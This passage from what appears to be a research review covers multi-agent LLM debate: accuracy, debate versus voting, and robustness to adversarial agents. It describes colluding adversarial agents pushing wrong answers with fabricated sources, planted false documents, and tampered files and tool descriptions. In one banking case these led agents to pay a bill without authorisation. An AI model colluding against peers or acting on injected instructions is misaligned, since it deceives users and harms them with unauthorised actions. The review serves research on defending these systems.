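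The theory also predicts that the agents' average accuracy will stay level from round to round. It does on most of the sets, but Qwen's agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic between rounds 1 and 5. These figures seem to leave out the first exchange of answers, because in the paper's notation agents have already read one another's answers by round 1. That exchange may lower accuracy the most. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic problems right, while the five debating agents averaged 54.0% in round 1. The theory doesn't predict a drop like that, so "no change on average" is better treated as a baseline that real debates can fall below or rise above.

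Marking errors can also affect the comparison between debate and voting. On GSM8K, Choi and colleagues found that debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when they used an older method to extract the agents' answers. When they had agents state their answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Some of the gains in early papers on debate may therefore come from how a program read the answers.

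### Where the argument's assumptions fail

The proof's most important assumption is that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so a sound argument and a confident mistake each add one ball. People who expect debate to work think agents can tell the two apart at least some of the time. If they can, the proof no longer applies.

Several later papers make this point formally. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with correctness. It also shows that more varied first answers can raise the chance of success before any discussion. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents that privately criticise what they read, as long as their criticism tends to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*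 (2026) discusses the neutrality result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate beats voting under certain conditions. None of these results contradicts Choi's, because each starts from different assumptions. It remains an open question whether real agents recognise better arguments often enough.

The proof also requires that each agent's chance of being right equal the average among the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when agents read only some of their peers, although Choi and colleagues measured a small effect in the debates they tested.

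When agents differ in accuracy, debate generally changes each agent's expected accuracy. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two are right 30% of the time, and each has a belief worth five balls in the model. After one round, the strong agent's expected accuracy falls to 75% and the weak agents' rises to 37.5%. The group's average stays at 50%, but anyone who could have used the strong agent alone would have been better off doing so.

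If agents can't recognise good arguments, a program can try to stop them from abandoning correct answers. Choi and colleagues tested this by freezing any agent's answer as soon as it was correct. In five-round debates on formal logic, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires the answer key, so it only shows how much there is to gain from protecting correct answers. A more practical rule let agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It raised Qwen's average in two-round debates from 73.3% to 76.3%, just short of the 76.9% from voting alone.

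### Another attempt can help without a debate

Debate gives each agent another chance to answer, which may help even if the other agents contribute nothing. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested this with teams of ten identical agents. In debate, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In a no-peer control, each agent saw only its own previous answer. A third condition showed each agent solutions to unrelated problems, to check whether extra text alone was distracting.

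They used GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, and a selection of difficult MMLU subjects. The final column of accuracies comes from the no-peer control:

| Questions and model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated solutions | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
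| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

On GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy compared with a single attempt, but agents that never saw a peer's answer did slightly better. Debate scored below this no-peer control in all six rows, and in four it was significantly worse than the best control. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

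The most extreme result is Ministral's on GSM-Hard, where agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time and agents with a wrong answer fixed it only 10.7% of the time. Showing agents unrelated solutions left accuracy 17 points below the no-peer control, and showing them peers' work on the same problem lowered it by another 10.6 points. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from Ministral handling longer prompts badly rather than from persuasion.

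Qwen's agents behaved much better. On GSM-Hard they made beneficial switches 18.8% of the time and harmful switches 6.9% of the time, but debate still performed worse than the controls. A higher rate of beneficial than harmful switches doesn't show that peers helped, because the agents might have improved more without them.

The study has two limits that matter to anyone defending debate. All three models are small, and the experimenters cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, roughly a hundred words. An agent may struggle to recognise a good argument from its opening alone.

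Debate can also spread errors when agents grade someone else's work. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a reference answer and asked them to mark solutions as correct or incorrect. Groups of three agents then criticised and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. The best group used three copies of Qwen3-4B and scored 87.04%, against 87.81% for one copy working alone. The best group of different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member.

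In some of these debates, an agent that had been right adopted another agent's confident wrong verdict. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents too little to discuss, and they note that other forms of debate might do better. Groups of identical agents lost less than one point, which is much weaker evidence of harm than the fall in the mixed groups.

### Where debate does better

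A broader comparison is kinder to debate. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, tested several methods on 13 datasets, seven of them text-only, with up to 500 questions from each. They compared standard peer debate among three agents with a vote over five independent answers. These are the averages on the text-only datasets:

| Model | One agent | Vote over five answers | Peer debate |
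|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

On average, peer debate beat the single agent with every model and beat the vote with four of the five, though only by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Debate beat the vote with all five models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but lost to both the vote and the single agent with all five on GPQA, where scores were lowest. One possible reason is that discussion works better when agents know enough to spot a mistake. That would also fit the results for two small models in *When Debate Helps* (2026), where Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept a clear gain across rounds.

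Ordering an agent to disagree did not help. *M3MAD-Bench* includes the method of Liang, He and colleagues, in which one debater must oppose the other. The method scored below a single agent on the text-only datasets with every model, and with Llama it averaged only 38.2%. Even an honest agent following such an instruction has to attack correct answers.

The evidence on variety among agents is mixed. Li, Duan and colleagues also tested agents that shared a model but used different methods of reasoning. This gave the highest average for all five models tested on questions with images, but did worse than a single agent every time on text-only questions. Groups of different models scored 72.9% on three text datasets, the same as the best group of identical models. This is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, but it isn't evidence that the models combined their strengths. Choi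 and colleagues found a small gain on medical questions from giving agents different professional roles, with two-round debate scoring 84.2% and voting 82.4%.

Honest agents can also correct more answers than they spoil, as they did in Li, Liu and Yuen's 6,925 debates. However, the study compared the results of debate with the group's own first vote, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from hearing peers and how much came from answering again.

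Li, Duan and colleagues read 100 failed debates from *M3MAD-Bench* and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, an agent gave the correct answer but the final step missed it. At most 18 involved a correct agent conforming to a wrong consensus, and that count also includes debates that broke down through repetition or formatting problems. A defence that only protects correct answers would therefore not help in most of these debates.

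### More agreement, but little new information

Agents can seem to persuade one another without changing their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had recent models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social opinion questions. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet an agent's final choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

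So an agent's polite "I agree" is poor evidence that an argument persuaded it. Qian's results might also mean that newer models are harder to sway, but opinion questions are a weak test of this because they have no correct answer, so no agent can point to a decisive error. An agent that hardly changes its position on a question about values might still change its answer after reading plausible algebra.

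*More Debate, Same Evidence* studied three GPT-5.5 agents that had to decide whether a supplied text supported a claim. Their second-round arguments added little to what agents had already written in the first round, with a median difference in meaning of 0.068, where 0 means no difference. Two of the agents, an "advocate" and a "domain expert", also tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.86 between their errors. All three agents had the same model and the same evidence, so they often repeated one another's arguments in different words.

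The panel was 8.5 points more accurate than a single GPT-5 mini agent on one dataset and 4.4 points less accurate on another. These differences combine the effect of debate with that of using a different model. When a reasoning model replaced GPT-5 mini as the single agent, the 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss. A fairer test compared the same panel with and without access to the earlier discussion. On one set of Wikipedia claims, accuracy was 83.6% with access and 78.8% without it, which suggests that the discussion helped there even though it contained few new ideas.

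Facts that agents had at the start can also drop out of a discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave each agent an initial position and some of the facts about a moral dilemma or news story. They then checked which important facts still appeared in the agents' responses. After three rounds on news stories, with every agent reading every other, 32.2% of these facts remained for GPT-4.1, 64.8% for Gemini 3 and 71.5% for Qwen 3.5. Agents' positions became more alike over the same rounds. An agent may leave out a fact to be brief, so its absence from the latest response doesn't show that the agent has lost it. But a reader who sees only the final responses could get a misleading picture of the issue even if every statement in them is true.

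## How much damage can an agent arguing for a wrong answer do?

An adversarial agent tries to talk the others out of correct answers, which honest agents sometimes do unintentionally. In experiments from 2024, adding one adversarial agent to a group of three lowered the group's accuracy by up to almost 40 percentage points. Two years later, with three colluding adversarial agents in a group of five, a system built on GPT-6 Astra missed only 2 of the 61 questions it got right without them. Newer models account for much of this gap, but the two studies also measured damage and chose the final answer in different ways.

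### One adversarial agent among three

The 2024 results come from Amayuelas and colleagues, who set up debates between three copies of one model, one of them adversarial. The agents revised their answers twice before a majority vote. The researchers used 100 questions each from MMLU, TruthfulQA, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and SCALR (legal reasoning about Supreme Court cases), and did five runs.

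With the adversarial agent present, the final vote was between 10 and almost 40 percentage points less accurate than in an honest debate. Some of this loss occurs because the adversary's wrong vote replaces an honest one. But in the simple case of two options and three equally accurate, independent agents, that replacement can lower accuracy by at most 29.6 points, so a loss of almost 40 is hard to explain unless the adversary also persuaded other agents.

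The honest agents' own answers show the persuasion more directly. This table gives the average accuracy of the two honest agents before they read anything and after the last round:

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | SCALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% → 28.3% | 61.6% → 33.5% | 53.6% → 30.6% | 53.3% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.5% → 33.5% | 54.6% → 27.4% | 43.1% → 15.9% | 46.8% → 28.0% |
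| Qwen-1.5-14B | 48.2% → 38.5% | 64.6% → 44.7% | 38.0% → 23.6% | 46.1% → 33.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 55.2% → 39.3% | 61.4% → 53.2% | 40.3% → 29.1% | 53.4% → 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% → 65.3% | 85.0% → 83.5% | 75.7% → 68.9% | 70.0% → 74.9% |

The worst result is Llama's on the medical questions. Its honest agents finished with 15.9% accuracy, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while their agreement with the adversarial agent rose from 30.0% to 72.9%. Agreement rose on all four question sets for every model except GPT-4o, for which it fell by 4.7 to 10.4 points.

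GPT-4o's adversarial agent didn't always defend its wrong answer. The legal questions are the fairest test of that model because the adversarial agent was right only 2.9% of the time by the last round. The honest agents' accuracy rose about 5 points during the debate on those questions. It fell almost 7 points on the medical questions, so misleading arguments could still hurt GPT-4o's accuracy.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) excludes half-hearted adversaries by using only those that reliably give a wrong first answer. It also gives the adversarial agent the same length limit as the honest agents, so that it can't gain influence just by writing more.

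Every group used one model for all three agents, so these results don't separate skill at persuading from skill at resisting. The GPT-4o agents faced a more capable opponent than the Llama agents did but still lost much less, which suggests that GPT-4o's advantage over Llama is larger in resisting than in persuading. A strong adversarial agent among weak honest ones could do more damage than any result in the table shows.

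### Colluding agents in *MADBench*

Liu and colleagues built *MADBench* to test a much wider range of attacks. It has 3,958 test cases based on 356 tasks:

- 100 factual questions, which agents answer with the help of a collection of documents
- 100 yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning
- 56 office, travel and banking tasks
- 100 harmful requests that a system should refuse

Each attack targets the material agents read, the agents themselves, or the coordinating model. In the standard setup, five GPT-4o agents debate for one round before the coordinating model decides.

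To test collusion, Liu and colleagues had one, two or three of the five agents defend the same wrong answer to the factual questions. They report the attack success rates only as percentages, but the number of questions behind each one can usually be worked out. No test had more than 100 questions, and the only fraction with a denominator that small that rounds to 28.30% is 15 out of 53. The table adds a 95% interval (by Wilson's method), which is roughly the range of true rates that could easily have produced each result:

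| Model | Colluding agents | Attack success rate | Probable count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 of 5 | 14.81% | 8 of 54 | 7.7–26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 5 | 16.98% | 9 of 53 | 9.2–29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 5 | 28.30% | 15 of 53 | 18.0–41.6% |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 5 | 6.90% | 4 of 58 | 2.7–16.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 5 | 3.28% | 2 of 61 | 0.9–11.2% |

(Two of the counts are less certain. 14.81% could also be 4 of 27 or 12 of 81, and 6.90% could be 2 of 29 or 6 of 87, but the counts in the table fit best with the others.)

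The intervals are wide. Going from one colluding agent to two added one question, which isn't evidence of an increase by itself. Going from one to three added seven, which probably reflects a real increase, though the intervals overlap. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5 by two questions, so this test can't establish which of the two is more robust.

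Adversarial agents did less damage when they didn't coordinate. When each chose its own wrong answer, the success rate was 7.55% with one adversarial agent and 11.32% with two or three. Three agents that told different peers different things succeeded only 5.66% of the time. A likely reason is that several agents with the same wrong answer look like a consensus, while agents with different wrong answers undermine one another.

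A lone adversarial agent has nobody to collude with, so the colluding and independent attacks should do almost equally well when there is only one. But the colluding attack succeeded 14.81% of the time (about 8 questions) and the independent attack 7.55% (about 4). Liu and colleagues note that the attacks also differed in their prompts and report formats. Those differences or chance could have caused the gap, so a gap of about four questions is too small to attribute to collusion. The gap of about nine questions with three adversarial agents is more convincing evidence that collusion helps.

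Few honest agents were persuaded in any of these tests. The highest harmful switch rate was 3.26%, with three colluding agents. That is probably 3 answers out of 92, with an interval of 1.1% to 9.2%, though the real uncertainty is a bit larger because the two honest agents answered the same questions. When the three adversarial agents worked independently, no honest agent made a harmful switch.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

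The two studies mostly agree on GPT-4o, the only model they both tested. Its honest agents kept most of their correct answers in both. The large losses in the 2024 study came from GPT-3.5 and three small open models, none of which *MADBench* tested. The low switching rate in *MADBench* is therefore not evidence against the earlier finding that weaker models are easy to persuade.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how the scores are calculated, since Amayuelas and colleagues count losses across all questions and an attack success rate doesn't. In *MADBench*, one colluding agent overturned 8 correct answers across GPT-4o's 100 questions, so it lowered accuracy by at most 8 points. Three colluding agents lowered it by at most 15 points with GPT-4o and 2 with GPT-6 Astra. Measured across all questions, even the strongest attack on GPT-4o falls at the lower end of the 2024 range, although it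 used three adversarial agents instead of one.

Another difference is that agents in the 2024 debates had to rely on memory, while those answering the factual questions in *MADBench* could search documents. An agent that can cite a document saying *Avatar* is the highest-grossing film has a stronger reason to keep its answer when other agents disagree than an agent that only remembers the fact.

The biggest difference is probably how the final decision is made. Three colluding agents out of five would always win a majority vote, but they won only 28.30% of the time when the coordinating model, which also read the agents' evidence, made the decision.

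The box-office question shows when this works. The colluding agents won after the honest agents stopped defending *Avatar*. In the run with independent adversarial agents, all three ended up supporting *Titanic*, but the honest agents stuck to *Avatar* and cited sources for it. The coordinating model chose *Avatar*, noting that the case for *Titanic* relied on fabricated sources. Here an outnumbered honest agent could still win, provided it kept defending the right answer. (This is one question, so it illustrates the mechanism without proving it.)

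A coordinating model isn't always safer than a vote. When four of five agents are honest and usually right, a vote protects the group quite well. *MADBench* doesn't compare the two methods on the same debates. The coordinating model is also a single point of failure. When Liu and colleagues compromised it directly, the attack succeeded on every question.

### Does debate reduce the harm a single agent would suffer?

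An attack that often defeats a debate might fool a single agent even more often. *MADBench* compares the two using an amplification factor, which is the harm under debate divided by the harm to a single agent. The factor is below 1 if debate reduces the harm and above 1 if debate increases it. It can be calculated only for attacks that can also be used against a single agent, such as planting false documents, so it excludes collusion, which needs a group.

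On the factual questions, debate made attacks aimed at the answer less successful. When three of the five agents had fabricated documents in their collections, the attack overturned 60.38% of the system's correct answers. The amplification factor was 0.74, which implies that the attack would have overturned about 82% of a single agent's correct answers. For tampered descriptions of the agents' tools, the success rate was 49.06% and the factor was 0.87.

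Damage can be serious even when the factor is below 1, since the fabricated documents made the system fail on most of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. They also did about twice as much damage as three colluding agents. An honest agent that finds a false document can cite it as evidence, which the coordinating model looks for. The comparison is imperfect because the documents also contained instructions for the agents that read them.

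The factor also overstates the benefit of debate, because the single agent always had the fabricated documents and two of the five debating agents did not. Those two could have helped the system even if the agents had never read one another's answers. To isolate the effect of debate, the comparison would need a group with the same mix of exposed and unexposed agents but no discussion.

Debate was much less helpful when agents could take actions. On the office, travel and banking tasks, it amplified the effects of tampered files in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered wrong results, unauthorised actions and the amount of computing used. In one banking task, the user asked only for an address update, but a tampered file led the agents to a bill containing payment instructions. Two of the five agents initially recommended paying it. After one round of debate, all five recommended paying, and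 the coordinating model sent the money. A single agent read the same bill and changed only the address.

Not every unauthorised action in *MADBench* is this serious. On the factual questions, the count includes cases where the coordinating model saved its answer to a file when the user had asked only for the answer, so the total is a poor guide to how often real harm would occur. Still, the banking case shows that agents can persuade one another to take unauthorised actions as well as to believe false claims.

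### Honest agents with false information

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison than *MADBench*. It compares each debate among three agents with a vote among three answers given separately, without discussion. All the agents were honest, but some received a short passage supporting a wrong answer, with no warning that it might be false. The same number received the passage in each debate and its matching vote.

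In tests of Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on everyday reasoning puzzles, moral judgments and factual questions, a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant or meaningless text usually changed accuracy by no more than 6 points, so the false content caused the harm, not the extra text.

With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than the matching vote. On moral judgments, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. In the vote, the other two agents outnumbered the misinformed one, while debate gave it a chance to persuade them. A group can therefore look robust to one bad source even when the discussion adds nothing or does harm.

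The result reversed when most agents were misinformed. When two or three of the three agents had seen the false passage, debate beat voting by up to 24 points for GLM and GPT-OSS. Llama benefited less consistently, and on the everyday reasoning puzzles debate did worse than voting. With all three agents misinformed, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen the false passage.

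Some of that recovery may come from agents answering more than once, which the matching vote didn't allow. Measuring how much would require a control in which agents answer repeatedly without seeing each other's answers.

Becker and colleagues also found that misinformed agents spread wrong answers by disagreeing with their peers more often, not by being more persuasive. A misinformed agent disagreed with a given peer 50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed one, so it had many more chances to change a peer's answer. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if the peer was misinformed than if the peer was also uninformed.

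A misinformed agent was also more persuasive when it spoke last in each round. Other agents then adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of disagreements, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. Some systems make this worse by letting the last speaker give the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, taking a vote instead scored 6 to 13 points higher on moral judgments for every model, and on the reasoning puzzles for GPT-OSS.

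On the reasoning puzzles, the groups took up true information more readily than false information. Giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25% to 28% of the harm of misleading all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and GLM showed no difference there.

These debates used only passages that GLM and GPT-OSS, two of the three models tested, both judged to support the intended wrong answer. On the two tasks with two possible answers, such passages were three to seven times as harmful as the other passages. The results therefore apply to fairly effective misinformation, and a typical false web page may do less damage.

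### Do more agents help?

Adding honest agents usually helps, mainly because the adversarial agent becomes a smaller part of the group. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, tested groups of one to five honest agents with one or two adversarial agents. The agents first answered alone and then spoke in turn for two more rounds. The questions were a mixture from MMLU, MedMCQA and CommonsenseQA, and the table gives the change in the group's accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and third rounds:

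| Model | Adversarial agents | 1 honest | 2 honest | 3 honest | 4 honest | 5 honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | −58 | −45 | −34 | −25 | −17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | −64 | −59 | −45 | −42 | −39 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | −52 | −32 | −13 | −5 | −8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2 | −78 | −47 | −30 | −22 | −13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | −58 | −31 | −16 | −7 | −6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | −67 | −41 | −29 | −20 | −13 |
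| QwQ-32B | 1 | −14 | −5 | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| QwQ-32B | 2 | −43 | −47 | −24 | −14 | −20 |

With one adversarial agent, the average loss across the four models falls from about 28 points with two honest agents to 9 with five. But a larger group helps much less if the number of adversarial agents grows with it. When one-third of the group is adversarial, the average loss is 28 points with two honest agents and one adversarial agent, and 25 points with four honest agents and two adversarial ones.

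A bigger group might also lose less accuracy because one persuaded agent can change the result in a group of three but often can't in a group of six, even if each agent is just as easy to persuade. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues also scored individual honest agents on how often they avoided the adversarial agent's answer and how long they took to give in. These scores generally rose as honest agents were added, though not at every step, so the extra agents seem to have helped one another resist persuasion as well as adding votes.

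Amayuelas and colleagues put one adversarial agent in groups of two to six on TruthfulQA. Larger groups finished with higher accuracy, but accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar proportion at every size. The extra honest votes helped, but the adversary apparently remained about as persuasive in larger groups.

Even without an adversary, larger groups do slightly better. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on competition maths problems was 53.4% with two agents, 55.8% with three, 53.4% with four, 57.0% with five and 56.6% with six. Researchers who find that adding honest agents improves accuracy under attack should therefore check how much adding them improves accuracy without an attack.

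Adding honest agents may also not be enough to counter a stronger adversary. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), a stronger adversarial agent remained effective when the number of honest agents doubled from four to eight, although training the honest agents against such attacks largely removed its effect.

### Do more rounds help?

The evidence so far suggests that extra rounds of debate rarely help against an attack. They give honest agents more time to notice a bad argument, but they also let the adversarial agent keep repeating it. Amayuelas and colleagues extended their three-agent debates on TruthfulQA to as many as nine rounds, but the groups didn't recover, and honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer kept it.

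In *MADBench*, three colluding agents succeeded 28.30%, 26.92% and 33.33% of the time after one, two and three rounds of debate. With only about 50 questions in each test, chance could easily produce these differences. Extra rounds don't help honest debates much either. In *M3MAD-Bench*, accuracy levelled off or fluctuated, and on the maths problems it fell slightly after the early rounds.

Much of the harm happens early. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy often fell more between the first and second rounds than between the second and third. With GPT-3.5, two honest agents and one adversarial agent, it fell by 30 points and then by 15. In six-round debates where the adversarial agent joined only after the honest agents had reached agreement, the honest agents resisted it better in every setting the researchers compared. So a round of discussion before the adversarial agent joins may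 help more than several rounds afterwards, though people running a real system would rarely know when to expect such an agent.

Judged debates can get worse at spotting false information as they go on. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, gave a model a factual question and a passage that might contain the wrong answer. For example, the correct year for a census of an Iranian village was 2006, but an altered passage said 1966. One debater started from the answer in the passage, the other started from the answer the model gave from memory, and a judge chose between them. This table gives the percentage of correct final answers after one, three and five rounds:

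| Model | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.7 → 83.3 → 90.3 | 24.0 → 14.0 → 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 → 96.0 → 96.0 | 57.3 → 45.7 → 45.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 55.7 → 94.7 → 97.0 | 26.3 → 21.7 → 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.7 → 98.7 → 99.3 | 50.3 → 30.0 → 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.7 → 92.3 → 93.3 | 35.7 → 28.3 → 25.7 |

Longer debates made every judge more willing to trust the passage, whether or not it was true. This produced large gains when the passage was true and smaller losses when it was false. If the judges had been getting better at telling true passages from false ones, their results would have improved in both cases.

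The judge isn't the only cause of the low scores on false passages, because the debater arguing from memory was often wrong too. Answering from memory alone, GPT-4o would have scored 50.0% on these questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have scored 47.7%. GPT-4o's actual score of 45.3% after five rounds is close to its memory-only score, but Sonnet's 24.7% is only about half of its own.

Whether the extra rounds are worthwhile depends on how often the passages are false. Zhou and colleagues gave true and false passages equal weight and found that every model did better after five rounds than after one. Sonnet gained 37.7 points on true passages and lost 25.7 on false ones, so it would do worse overall only if more than about 59% of its passages were false. For GPT-4o the figure is about 68%. Ordinary search results are unlikely to contain that many false passages, but an attacker who controls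 what the system reads could easily supply them.

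## What makes a model give up a correct answer?

A model can give up a correct answer because most of its peers reject it or because one of them argues well against it. Yielding to a majority or to an argument is not always a mistake. Agreement among peers is good evidence if they worked independently, but weak evidence if they copied one another or colluded. A good argument is worth following even if only one agent makes it, and the model can try to check it.

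In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B answer questions about short stories after reading the answers and explanations of five other agents. In one story, a witness says that a fight began when a bartender refused to serve a man, who then threw a bottle at the bartender's head. Three adversarial agents argued that nobody could tell who started the fight, and Qwen gave the same answer, citing "the majority of the responses". In another story, a woman comforts a friend after a break-up while a man stands by uncomfortably. Only two of the five agents claimed that the woman was the one who lacked compassion, but Qwen chose their answer on the grounds that they offered "a more nuanced view".

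A model's explanation of its decision may not reflect the actual cause, so experiments that vary one influence at a time give better evidence. The main influences are how many peers disagree, how expert they appear, how they argue, and which model receives their arguments.

### How many peers disagree

In the main experiment by Ko and colleagues, a listener reads an answer and a one-sentence explanation from each of five peers, in random order, and then gives the final answer. Between zero and five of the peers are adversarial, and they all defend the same wrong option. All six agents run the same model. This table gives the listener's accuracy on the science, maths and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro:

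| Model | Alone | 0 adversarial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.1% | 58.7% | 57.7% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 23.3% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.3% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 37.2% | 30.3% | 22.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 40.8% | 26.5% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 32.5% | 25.5% | 20.2% | 17.5% |
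| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3% | 38.2% | 37.8% | 34.2% | 20.3% | 10.3% | 0.5% |

For every model, the third adversarial agent did more damage than the first two combined. It added only one more sentence of argument, but it gave the wrong answer a majority. The models therefore seem to have yielded much more to the majority than to the arguments.

However, the setup probably encourages counting. The listener was told to combine all the agents' views into a single conclusion and not to explain its answer. Unlike in a standard peer debate, it never saw an earlier answer of its own. Its role was closer to a coordinating model's than a debater's. Each adversarial agent also replaced an honest one, so the listener lost support as it gained opposition.

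A single adversary can lower a model's accuracy far more when no other agent supports the correct answer. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro with three misleading messages in a row. Accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.3%, so GPT-4o gave up 51.1% of its correct answers. In the table above, one adversarial agent among four honest ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than 3 points. The questions and prompts differ, and three messages leave more room for argument than one sentence, but the contrast fits Wynn and colleagues' finding that harmful switches in peer debates were most common when no other agent shared the correct answer.

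GPT-4o also corrected 85.3% of its wrong answers after three messages supporting the correct answer, so it did respond to the difference between good and bad arguments. *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026) reports that models readily drop correct answers when their opponent has learned to persuade.

### How expert the peers appear

People often defer to experts, and a model might do the same. Ko and colleagues tested this by changing which model the adversarial agents ran, without telling the listener. Any expertise therefore had to show in the writing. Here is the listener's accuracy on MMLU-Pro against three adversarial agents:

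| Model behind the adversarial agents | Qwen2.5-7B listening | Qwen2.5-14B listening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.4% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.6% | 31.3% |

The smaller Qwen did the least damage to both listeners. Otherwise, damage didn't closely follow ability, since GPT-4o did less than the much smaller Gemma and Qwen2.5-14B. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more persuasive to others in the same family, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma was just as effective against a Qwen listener. GPT-4o may also have argued weakly for the wrong answer, as it did in the 2024 debates run by Amayuelas and colleagues.

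Expertise also mattered much less when the adversarial agent was outnumbered. When only one of the five peers was adversarial, the choice of model for that peer changed Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by less than half a point. The choice of model mattered most on yes-or-no questions about whether a request needed an outside tool. On those questions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy was 39.0% with three adversarial agents running Qwen2.5-7B and 8.8% with three running Qwen2.5-14B.

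A more direct test describes the peer's expertise in words. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, gave three small models a question, an earlier answer of their own and a peer's argument for a different answer. They introduced the peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They then measured

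$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

where $Y$ is the peer's answer and $X$ is the listener's earlier one. A change in $m$ shows how much a description alters the odds that the listener will choose the peer's answer over its own. Converted from logarithms, the changes are:

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public → professor | odds × 1.08 | odds × 1.01 | odds × 2.2 |
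| Poor record → strong record | odds × 1.8 | odds × 2.4 | odds × 6.7 |

The record influenced all three models more than the title did. A professor with a poor record was even less persuasive than a peer with no description. This is sensible, because a good record is evidence that someone is right. However, the record in this experiment was just a sentence in the prompt, and a dishonest agent could write a similar sentence about itself.

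### Two benchmarks for peer pressure

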